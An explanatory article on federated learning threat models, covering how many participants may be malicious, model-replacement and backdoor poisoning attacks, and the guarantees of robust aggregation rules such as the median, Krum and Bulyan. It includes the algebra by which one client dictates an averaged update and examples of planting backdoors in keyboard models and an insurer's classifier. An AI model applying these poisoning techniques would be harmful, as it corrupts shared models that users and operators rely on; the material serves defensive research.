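# Threat models for malicious participants in federated learning: how many there are and what they know about the labels

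## How federated learning works and where a malicious participant can act

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate owners hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each owner runs part of the computation on its own records and sends only the result to a coordinator. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for models that learn from phones, where the most useful data, such as typed messages and photos, is also the most private. Researchers and companies have since extended it to organisations such as banks and hospitals, which are often not allowed to share their records directly.

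The coordinator in federated learning never sees the raw data, so it cannot directly tell whether a participant trained properly or made up the numbers it sent. Research on attacks by participants therefore starts from assumptions about the attackers. Two important ones are how many participants are malicious and whether they can see the training labels, the correct answers that the model learns to reproduce.

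Assumptions about how many participants are malicious and what they know about the labels depend on how the data is split. In horizontal federated learning, the participants, or clients, hold different examples with the same features. For example, each phone might store its own user's typing. In vertical federated learning, the participants, or parties, hold different features of the same examples. For example, an insurer and a fitness tracker maker might hold different data about the customers they share.

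### One round of horizontal training

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is the standard example. Google's Gboard was one of the company's earliest adopters of federated learning, according to Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, and its models suggest words, correct typing errors and complete phrases. Each phone is a client. The operator of the app runs a server, which repeats a cycle that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break into five steps:

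1. The server picks $n$ of the $N$ eligible clients. A phone might be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. It sends them the current model, a long list of numbers $w$ (the weights), together with a training program.
3. Each chosen phone trains the model on its own text. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error (the gradient), takes a short step that way, and repeats. It ends with its own version of the weights, $w_i$.
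4. Each phone returns its update $u_i = w_i - w$, and the server combines the updates by an aggregation rule.
5. The server adds the combined update to $w$, and the next round begins.

The original aggregation rule, Federated Averaging, is a weighted mean:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 1,$$

where McMahan and colleagues set each weight $a_i$ in proportion to the number of examples on client $i$. Many systems also multiply the sum by a server learning rate, which is 1 here for simplicity.

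Avent and colleagues give typical sizes for training on phones: a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports live tests on English keyboards with 500 phones per round over 3,000 rounds. Such a test involves at most 1.5 million contributions, so in a population of hundreds of millions, most phones would never take part and few would do so twice.

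According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who takes over a phone can change its local data, its training procedure and settings, and the weights it submits. The attacker can change these again in each round the phone joins, but can't control the server's aggregation rule or the training on honest phones. Many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This protects users' privacy, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also prevents the server from spotting a strange update or tracing it to a phone.

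### One step of vertical training

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer that wants to predict the risk of taking on an applicant. The insurer has labels for past customers but lacks data on how active they are, so it buys the use of those features from a wearables company. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels and the final classifier. The wearables company is a passive party, which supplies only features. There may be other passive parties, such as a healthcare centre.

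The companies first agree on payment and the model's design. They then match their records by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the customers they share without exposing the rest. They train the model on small batches of those shared customers. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the general procedure. For one customer, a single training step runs as follows.

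Party $k$ feeds its features $x_k$ through its own local model $g_k$, which has weights $\theta_k$, and obtains an embedding $e_k = g_k(x_k;\theta_k)$. An embedding is a vector that summarises the features in a form people cannot read. The passive parties send their embeddings to the active party, which joins all of them end to end and runs them through its classifier $h$. It compares the prediction with the label $y$ and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error:

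$$\ell = L\big(h(e_1,\dots,e_K),\, y\big).$$

The active party adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss. It also returns to each party the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial e_k$, which indicates how the loss would change if each entry of that party's embedding moved slightly. The party combines this with what it knows about its own model, by the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k}\,\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial \theta_k},$$

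and updates $\theta_k$. The wearables company thus learns to produce useful embeddings without receiving a single label, although the gradients depend on the labels and can betray them. (Some systems replace the trained classifier with a fixed function that merges the parties' outputs, and in some the active party has no features of its own. The exchange of outputs and gradients is the same.)

After horizontal training, every phone can run the finished model by itself, but after vertical training each party still has only its own piece. All the parties must therefore take part whenever the insurer wants a prediction. This means a malicious wearables company can send false embeddings both during training and later, when a particular person applies for a policy.

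### How one client can dictate a plain average

Federated Averaging offers no protection against a client that ignores the protocol. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Suppose client $n$ is malicious and wants the combined update to equal some vector $T$ of its choosing. It sends

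$$u_n = \frac{1}{a_n}\Big(T - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i u_i\Big), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i = T.$$

The client subtracts everyone else's contribution and substitutes its own. If $T$ is the difference between the current model and one the attacker has trained, the server finishes the round with the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

The proof assumes the attacker knows every honest update, which no phone does. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) explains how a client can estimate their sum instead. Once the model is close to its final state, honest updates are small and change little from round to round, so the client can subtract its own part from the last combined change.

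The estimate need not be good. With equal weights $a_i = 1/n$, let $S$ be the true sum of the other updates and $\hat S$ the attacker's guess. The attacker sends $nT - \hat S$, and the server computes

$$\frac{S + nT - \hat S}{n} = T + \frac{S-\hat S}{n}.$$

Averaging also divides the attacker's error by $n$. Even a client that sends $nT$ without guessing the other clients' updates obtains $T$ plus roughly the average honest update, which is close to zero late in training. The client does need to know its own weight in the average, since that determines the factor by which it must multiply $T$.

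This describes only one round, so it is a poor guide to how much lasting harm a lone client can do. Honest clients keep training afterwards, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the distortion to last only a few rounds, possibly one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as less realistic in practical systems and treats gradual poisoning over many rounds as the realistic case. In a round of 500 phones, the malicious update must also be hundreds of times larger than the change it is meant to cause, so a server that limits the length of each update would weaken the attack.

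Still, the algebra explains why so much work has gone into robust aggregation rules, which replace the mean with an aggregate that a malicious minority cannot shift arbitrarily far. The server could cancel the attack by giving the malicious client a weight of zero, as Blanchard and colleagues note, but it would first have to know which client that was.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of deployment

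Sending an invented update is model poisoning, a term that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the training data, and the software computes an update from it as usual. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest case, an attacker who relabels every "apple" in its data as "banana". For a keyboard model, data poisoning could mean filling a phone with invented sentences.

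A model poisoner can imitate any data poisoning attack by sending the update that the poisoned data would produce. The reverse is probably not true, because some updates could not come from any data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function $\max(x,y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can report a million. However, a model poisoner must break into the device and get past its operating system's security, whereas a data poisoner only has to influence what the device records, and can plausibly do so on many more devices. The number of attackers one should assume therefore depends on the type of attack.

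Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, so that everyone's keyboard suggests worse words. Proofs usually cover the extreme version, a Byzantine participant, which may send anything. A backdoor attack changes the output only for inputs that contain a chosen trigger. The trigger can occur naturally, such as the opening words of a sentence that the keyboard then completes with a brand name, or it can be an artificial pattern that the attacker adds. In the insurer's case, the wearables company could add such a pattern to the embedding of an applicant who ought to fail, so that the classifier approves the policy. Routine testing may not reveal a backdoor, because accuracy on other inputs stays high.

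A participant's influence depends on the deployment. Cross-device training involves thousands to billions of devices such as phones, and the server samples a small fraction of them each round. Cross-silo training involves between two and about a hundred organisations. Vertical training is typically cross-silo, and in horizontal cross-silo training all the organisations normally take part in every round. If the weights are equal, one phone among 500 sampled supplies 0.2 per cent of a single round's average, while one bank in a consortium of ten supplies a tenth of every average and can adapt its attack as it watches the model change.

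### What a threat model fixes

A threat model is the set of assumptions under which a claim about an attack or a defence holds. For malicious participants it has to fix the attacker's goal, its capability, the number of participants it controls and its knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues organise horizontal attacks by objective, knowledge and capability, with practical ranges for the number of compromised clients. Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same headings for vertical ones. For a backdoor in each of the two examples, the parts might look like this:

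| | Phone keyboard | Insurer and wearables company |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete certain sentences with a chosen word | Have an ineligible applicant approved |
| Capability | Alter the text on a phone, or the update it sends | Send any embedding, in training and at prediction |
| Number | $f$ of the $n$ phones in a round | One of a few parties |
| Knowledge | The phone's own text; the current model, if the attacker has broken into a selected phone | Its own features, local model and the gradients it receives |

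In cross-device training, the malicious share of a round matches the malicious share of the population only on average. If one phone in a thousand is malicious, a random round of 500 phones contains 0.5 malicious phones on average, and about 39 per cent of rounds contain at least one. Guarantees for an aggregation rule concern the number of malicious updates, $f$, among the $n$ updates it combines, rather than the malicious share of the population.

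Most of this work also assumes that the server is honest. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues justify this by arguing that the operator has no reason to damage its own model. The assumption matters because, as Avent and colleagues observe, anyone who compromises the server can easily carry out either kind of attack, which would make counting malicious clients pointless.

Researchers usually start by assuming an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the participants whose contributions the server combines are malicious ($f < n/2$). This limit comes from proofs that no aggregation rule can give a general guarantee beyond it. It is not an estimate of how many phones or companies an attacker could control. Some researchers put the realistic share far lower. Others drop the majority assumption because an attacker may be able to create as many clients as they want.

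What an attacker initially knows about the labels depends heavily on the protocol. A client that trains a keyboard to predict the next word already has labels for its own data, because each label is the word the user typed. McMahan and colleagues call such text self-labelled. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reports that its applications typically inferred labels from clicks or typed words. An attacker on a phone can therefore flip or imitate labels immediately, but which additional labelled data would help it is an open question.

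Only the insurer holds the labels, and Zhao and colleagues stress that it need not reveal what it is predicting or even how many classes there are. To plant a backdoor that makes the model predict "approve", the wearables company would first have to find out which of its records have that label, and researchers disagree about whether it could.

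## The case for assuming that fewer than half are malicious

Researchers who prove guarantees for robust aggregation assume that most clients are honest. Once malicious clients supply half of the updates, no server can guarantee a good model unless it has information beyond the clients' messages. When they supply less than half, guarantees are possible, but their strength depends on the malicious share and on how much the honest clients differ.

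To make this precise, one has to define success. Some of the clients may be training on invented data, so it makes little sense to minimise the average loss of all $n$. Theorists aim for the average loss of the honest clients instead. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call an algorithm $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient if its final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$L_H(\hat w) - \min_w L_H(w) \le \varepsilon,$$

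where $H$ is the set of $n-f$ honest clients and $L_H$ is their average loss. The inequality has to hold whichever $f$ clients are malicious and whatever they send. The server may know $f$, but not who the malicious clients are.

### Two worlds that look the same to the server

Suppose the clients fall into two camps of equal size. Each client in camp A behaves as if its loss were $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which is smallest at $w=0$, and each client in camp B as if its loss were $\tfrac12\|w-z\|^2$, which is smallest at $w=z$.

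In one possible world, camp A is honest and camp B is malicious. The malicious clients do nothing conspicuous. They follow the protocol faithfully, but on invented data. In the other world, camp B is honest and camp A has invented its data. The server receives exactly the same messages in both worlds, so it ends with the same model $\hat w$. That model's excess loss is $\tfrac12\|\hat w\|^2$ if camp A is honest and $\tfrac12\|\hat w-z\|^2$ if camp B is. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so

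$$\max\left\{\tfrac12\|\hat w\|^2,\ \tfrac12\|\hat w-z\|^2\right\} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\left(\|\hat w\|^2+\|\hat w-z\|^2\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac18\|z\|^2.$$

The server does best by choosing the midpoint, $\hat w = z/2$, which gives an error of exactly $\|z\|^2/8$ in both worlds. The error is therefore at least 12.5 when $\|z\|$ is 10 and at least 125,000 when $\|z\|$ is 1,000. Because $z$ can be arbitrarily large, no value of $\varepsilon$ can bound the error.

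Making the server's choices random does not help, because its output has the same distribution in both worlds, so the inequality holds for the expected loss. The argument also works when malicious clients are the majority ($f > n/2$). Each camp then has $n-f$ members, and the remaining clients are malicious and send the same messages in both worlds.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) state in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that no deterministic algorithm can give such a guarantee once $f \ge n/2$. Allouah and colleagues credit them with this limit and use a similar pair of scenarios to show that it can fall below one half when honest clients' data differ.

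The attackers send no outsized updates and do not need to see anyone else's, and the honest clients in each world agree with one another perfectly. The proof assumes only that the server has nothing but the clients' messages to tell honest clients from malicious ones. If the server had even a small set of trustworthy examples of its own, it could check which group's model fits them, and the proof would no longer apply.

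The same reasoning appears in information theory. Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026), in *Communication with Adversarial Users*, survey channels on which a legitimate sender may be malicious. They explain that if two scenarios produce the same distribution of signals at the receiver, no decoder can distinguish them, so a decoder can reliably recover only what is the same in both. For the two camps, the right answer is 0 in one scenario and $z$ in the other, so it can't be reliably recovered.

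If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, any two groups that could be the honest one must overlap. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, two such groups have $n-f$ members each and share at least $n-2f$. For example, if 40 of 100 clients are malicious, any two candidate groups of 60 share at least 20 clients. These shared clients are honest whichever group is the honest one, which keeps the correct answers for the two groups close together as long as honest clients resemble one another. Many of the field's error bounds have $n-2f$ in the denominator, which reaches zero when half of the clients are malicious.

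### The breakdown point and the median

Statisticians had studied much the same problem decades earlier, with corrupted measurements in place of malicious clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the breakdown point to work by Huber in 1973 and Donoho in 1982, and defines it for federated learning as the smallest malicious fraction at which the expected distance between the final model and the best model becomes infinite. A single bad value is enough to break down a mean, however many good values there are. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest that the two-world argument allows.

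An example with nine clients and a single coordinate of the update shows why. Suppose five honest clients send 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, and four malicious clients each send 1,000. The mean is about 446, but the median, the fifth-smallest value, is 2.4. If the malicious clients send −1,000 instead, the median is 2.0. The malicious clients cannot move the median outside the range of honest values. For it to exceed 2.4, all five honest values would have to be below it, but only four of the nine values can be below the median.

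Now suppose the attacker takes over the client that sent 2.4. Four honest values remain, from 2.0 to 2.3, and five clients send 1,000. The median, which is the fifth of the nine values in order, is now 1,000. The attacker can set the median to any number by having all five clients send it.

Even four attackers could move the result as low as 2.0 or as high as 2.4 when the honest mean was 2.2. This hardly matters if honest clients nearly agree. But if the honest values had ranged from −50 to 50, the same four clients could have moved the result to either extreme. A robust rule limits the damage to roughly the spread of the honest updates, which can be large.

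### Aggregation rules and the majorities they need

A real model has many coordinates, often millions. The simplest extension takes the median of each coordinate separately.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean uses more of the honest information. For each coordinate, the server sorts the $n$ values, discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the other $n-2f$. If a malicious value remains, there are at most $f-1$ others, so at least one of the values discarded from each end is honest, and the remaining malicious value lies within the honest range. The rule needs $n>2f$, because otherwise no values remain to average. The server also has to choose $f$ in advance. If it trims two values from each end of nine and three clients send 1,000, one of those values remains among the five being averaged and raises the average above 200.

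Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it in the same work in which they proved that one client can dictate a weighted sum. For each update $u_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a list $N_i$, and computes the score

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2.$$

It then uses only the update with the lowest score. An update far from the others gets a high score. Malicious clients might try to avoid this by all sending the same update, so that the distances between them are zero. The condition $n>2f+2$ makes the list longer than $f$, so they cannot fill it by themselves. For example, with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, the list has 12 entries. For a malicious update, at most ten of these can come from the other malicious clients, so at least two are honest.

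Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the honest clients' work than Krum does. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses both rules with a slightly longer list, the $n-f$ closest updates including $u_i$ itself, and needs only $n>2f$. The two extra clients that Krum originally required therefore seem to come from its definition and proof, not from the idea of comparing distances.

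A large change in one coordinate may not be detectable from the distance between whole updates. Suppose honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates. The distance between two of them is then $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$. An attacker can copy an honest update, change one coordinate by 10, and be no further from that update than another honest client typically is.

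El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. The server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, moving the chosen update to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist has $n-2f$ members. For each coordinate, it then averages the $n-4f$ shortlisted values closest to their median. Up to $f$ of the shortlisted updates may be malicious, so an honest majority requires $n-2f>2f$. Bulyan's exact condition, $n\ge 4f+3$, leaves at least three values to average. With this second round of protection, the server can tolerate only about half as many attackers as with Krum alone.

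| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients out of 25 | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $n>2f$ | 12 | 49 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $n>2f$ | 12 | 49 |
| Krum, original proof | $n>2f+2$ | 11 | 48 |
| Krum and Multi-Krum, proof by Bareilles and colleagues | $n>2f$ | 12 | 49 |
| Bulyan | $n\ge 4f+3$ | 5 | 24 |

Researchers disagree about whether Bulyan's protection justifies that drawback. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the errors of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, while Bulyan's does not. Zhu and colleagues reply that Bulyan's proof relies on the stronger assumption that the distance between two honest updates stays below a constant however large the model is. If that distance grows with the model, as the analysis of Krum assumes, Bulyan's error grows too.

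### What attackers can do below the limit

Meeting a rule's condition guarantees only that the error is finite. To measure its size, Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$. For a rule $F$, it is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

$$\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2$$

holds for all possible updates and for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, with $\bar u_S$ as their mean. The average on the right is the variance of the honest updates. A coefficient of 4 thus means that the aggregate can be at most two honest standard deviations from the honest mean.

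No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If all the clients that sent 0 are honest, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must output 0. But the honest group could instead consist of the $f$ clients that sent 1 and $n-2f$ of those that sent 0. Its mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and its variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, so the squared error of outputting 0 is $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance.

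With 100 clients, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 malicious clients, 0.33 for 20, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49, so the guarantee weakens considerably before it disappears.

Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it performed better in experiments, but by Bareilles and colleagues' account nobody had proved that it was robust. Their 2026 proof covers every $m$ from 1 to $n-f$ and gives

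$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}.$$

For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Multi-Krum averaging 80 updates has an upper bound of about 4.4 on its coefficient, compared with 7.8 for Krum. This keeps the aggregate within 2.1 honest standard deviations of the honest mean, instead of 2.8. Bareilles and colleagues also construct bad cases showing that the true coefficient in this example is at least 1.3 for Multi-Krum and 1.6 for Krum. The possible ranges overlap, so the proof does not settle which rule has the better worst case. It does give Multi-Krum, which was already in use, the same kind of theoretical guarantee as the other rules.

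These coefficients take the spread of honest updates as given. Some of that spread is unavoidable, because each client has a limited amount of data. Suppose every client has $s$ examples from the same distribution, a fraction $\delta=f/n$ of the clients is malicious, and the model has $d$ parameters. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curve upwards around it, Zhu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in the final parameters is at least of the order of

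$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{s}+\frac{d}{ns}}.$$

The term $d/(ns)$ reflects the usual error in estimating $d$ numbers from $ns$ examples, and it shrinks as more clients join. The term $\delta/s$ does not depend on $n$, so recruiting ten times as many phones with the same malicious share does not reduce it. Only more data on each phone would help, because the scatter of honest updates masks malicious ones, and that scatter is proportional to $1/\sqrt s$.

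How quickly the error falls as attackers become rarer depends on how extreme honest updates can be. If we assume only that honest updates have limited variance, a fraction $\delta$ of honest clients could send updates about $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations from the mean. A fraction $\delta$ of malicious clients can imitate these outliers and shift the mean by $\delta\times 1/\sqrt\delta=\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations. Yin and colleagues (2018), whose work Zhu and colleagues build on, assumed that extreme honest updates are rarer, and their lower bound has the term $\delta/\sqrt s$ instead. Cutting the malicious share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces this part of the error roughly threefold under the weaker assumption and tenfold under the stronger one.

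Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that the error of one robust method shrinks towards zero as training continues, which appears to contradict any such lower limit on the error. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the 2021 proof's assumption that gradients are independent from round to round, roughly as if every client drew fresh examples each time. Their own bound is for clients that reuse a fixed dataset. A phone whose owner keeps typing may be closer to the first case, while a hospital with an archive of scans may be closer to the second.

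The familiar rules fall well short of the bound. For the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the malicious term is $\delta d/s$ instead of $\delta/s$, which makes that part of the error a thousand times larger in a model with a million parameters. Zhu and colleagues adapt a method called filtering to avoid this. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance in that direction is suspiciously high, the server reduces the weight of the updates that lie furthest out, and repeats the process until the variance is acceptable. It then averages what is left. Filtering removes $d$ from the malicious term and keeps a breakdown point of one half, but the other term becomes $d^2/(ns)$. A related method also removes $d$ from the malicious term, but breaks down at one third. Other versions come close to the best possible error in both terms, but nobody has fully determined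 their breakdown points. When Zhu and colleagues wrote, it was still an open problem whether a fast method could have both the best error and the best breakdown point.

Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, which satisfies every condition in the table. But each of the earlier rules they compared failed under at least one attack. The trimmed mean failed under an attack designed for it, and the median failed under a different model poisoning attack. Filtering did not fail under any of the attacks. The models were small and the attacks dated from 2020 or earlier, but the results illustrate that a rule can lose much of its accuracy even when the conditions of its theorem are met.

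### The one-third limit without a trusted server

All of this relies on an honest server, which receives one update from each client and sends everyone the same model. If participants exchange updates directly, a malicious one can send different updates to others. The honest participants must therefore agree on what each participant sent before combining the updates. Without signatures, agreement requires $f<n/3$, as Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980.

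The difficulty appears even with three hospitals, one of which may be malicious. Hospital A sends "yes" or "no" to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. The honest hospitals must agree on a value, and if A is honest, it must be the one A sent.

- Suppose A is honest and sends "yes" to both, but C is malicious and tells B that it heard "no". B has to settle on "yes".
- Suppose A is honest and sends "no" to both, but B is malicious and tells C that it heard "yes". C has to settle on "no".
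- Suppose A is malicious and sends "yes" to B and "no" to C, who report this truthfully. B has heard "yes" from A and "no" from C, so it settles on "yes". C has heard "no" from A and "yes" from B, so it settles on "no". Two honest hospitals now disagree.

More rounds of messages do not help. The argument extends to any network in which a third or more of the participants are malicious, because one can divide the participants into three groups of at most $f$ members and treat each group as one hospital.

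With digital signatures, C could not forge a message from A, and two conflicting messages signed by A would prove that A had lied. Participants could then agree on the list of updates and all apply the same aggregation rule to it, so the limit on the malicious fraction would be the one set by that rule, such as one half for the median. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya assume a trusted server for their main results and require $f<n/3$ to replace it with a peer-to-peer network.

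*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) has an even lower limit. It lets participants compute an approximate median without a server and without revealing their updates, and was tested with up to a million participants. It hides each value in a random polynomial of degree $t$ and gives participants points on the curve as shares. Participants can recover the value from any $t+1$ shares but learn nothing about it from $t$.

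The underlying protocol is secure if fewer than a third of the participants who hold shares are malicious, and the overlap between groups of shares helps explain why. Suppose $t$ of the $n$ shares are false. Any two groups of $n-t$ shares have at least $n-2t$ in common, so two different polynomials that each match $n-t$ shares would agree on at least $n-2t$ points. Two different polynomials of degree $t$ can agree on at most $t$ points, so only one can match $n-t$ shares when $n>3t$. GISKARD requires $f<n/4$ because it uses a faster multiplication protocol and assigns the work to small, randomly chosen committees.

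### How recent work justifies the assumption

Researchers still defend the assumption of an honest majority by arguing that defences can fail without one. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, propose a defence in which the server compresses each update, measures how the compression distorts it, and gives less weight to updates whose distortion differs from the majority's. They argue that any defence of this kind needs fewer than half of the clients to be malicious ($f<n/2$), because a malicious majority "can define the dominant behavior observed by the server". Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, observe that robustness is generally not feasible when half or more of the workers are malicious, and therefore assume fewer than half.

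These are good reasons to restrict a theorem, but they are not evidence about attackers. Shome and Eiers test their defence with 9 malicious clients out of 25, on three datasets and against six attacks. It has the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and is within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. An operator can learn from these results how the defence performs when 36 per cent of clients are malicious and honest clients have similar data, but still has to find out whether 36 per cent is plausible.

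The attackers in these proofs may also be more capable than real ones. Li and colleagues assume that malicious workers see everyone else's messages, know the server's aggregation rule and coordinate with one another. A guarantee against such attackers also holds against weaker ones, but it may greatly overstate the harm that weaker ones would do. This criticism applies less to the impossibility proof, because camp B only needs to run the normal software on invented data.

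The malicious share varies from round to round, so malicious clients can outnumber honest ones in some rounds even when most of the population is honest. If 40 per cent of a large population were malicious and the server sampled 25 clients, malicious clients would be the majority in about 15 per cent of rounds. With 500 clients per round, this would happen in only a few rounds per million.

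## Why the tolerable share is often well below one half

A minority of attackers can defeat a rule designed for an honest majority when the sample of clients is unlucky. Differences between honest clients' data also lower the share of attackers the rule can tolerate, even when every client takes part in every round.

### How heterogeneity moves the breakdown point

Many guarantees assume that the variance of the honest gradients stays below a constant $G^2$ for every model $w$. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. In their example, one client has the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and another has a loss that does not depend on $w$. The gradients are $w$ and 0, so their variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper bound.

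They therefore use a weaker condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which was already common in work on federated learning without attackers. It holds if, for every model $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

The honest clients' average gradient $\nabla L_H$ is zero at the model that is best for them as a group, so $G^2$ limits how much their individual gradients can still differ there. $B$ limits how quickly these differences can grow as the model moves away from that point. In the regression example, the average gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

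Suppose $G$ is positive and the honest clients' average loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$. Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then be $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

The breakdown point is one half only if $B=0$. It is a third for $B^2=1$, a quarter for $B^2=2$ and a tenth for $B^2=8$.

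With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the error is at least $G^2/(24\mu)$ if $B^2=0$ and three times as much, $G^2/(8\mu)$, if $B^2=2$. If five of the 20 are malicious, the lower bound rises to $G^2/(16\mu)$ for $B^2=0$. For $B^2=2$, the denominator is then zero, and no guarantee remains even though 15 clients are honest.

$B$ depends on the task. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition always holds with $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, this gives $B^2=19$ and a breakdown point of 1/21, under 5 per cent. A smaller $B$ may also satisfy the condition on a particular dataset, and then the true limit is higher.

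### Why honest clients in the middle do not help

The proof refines the two-world argument for one half. It divides the clients into three groups:

- $f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w-z\|^2$, which is smallest at $z$.
- $f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$, which is smallest at 0.
- The other $n-2f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2K}\|w\|^2$, which is also smallest at 0 but almost flat when $K$ is large.

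Either the clients that prefer $z$ are malicious or the $f$ clients that strongly prefer 0 are, and the server cannot tell which. The other $n-2f$ clients are honest in both cases. Such clients normally keep the best models for the two cases close together, but here their losses are flat, so they have hardly any preference. The best model is therefore at 0 if the clients that prefer $z$ are malicious, and near $z$ if the clients that prefer 0 are.

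The dissimilarity condition is all that could rule this example out. Suppose the clients that prefer $z$ are honest. Each of them sends some gradient $g$, while the $n-2f$ other honest clients send almost nothing. The mean of the honest gradients is then about $\frac{f}{n-f}\,g$ and their variance about $\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\|g\|^2$, so the variance is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared length of the mean. The condition allows this if

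$$B^2\ge\frac{n-2f}{f},\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac fn\ge\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

In that case $K$ can be arbitrarily large, with $\|z\|^2$ growing in proportion, so the unavoidable error has no upper bound. Below the limit, the condition caps $K$, so the unavoidable error is the finite one given in the theorem.

Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Gradient descent with an aggregation rule whose robustness coefficient is $\kappa$ ends with an error of at most

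$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)},\qquad\text{provided } \kappa B^2<1.$$

With the smallest possible coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, the condition again becomes $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$. But the aggregation rules in use have larger coefficients. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Multi-Krum's coefficient is between 1.3 and 4.4. The guarantee then holds only if $B^2$ is below a threshold between 0.23 and 0.77, whereas the theoretical limit allows values up to 3.

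### Failure at about one quarter in an experiment

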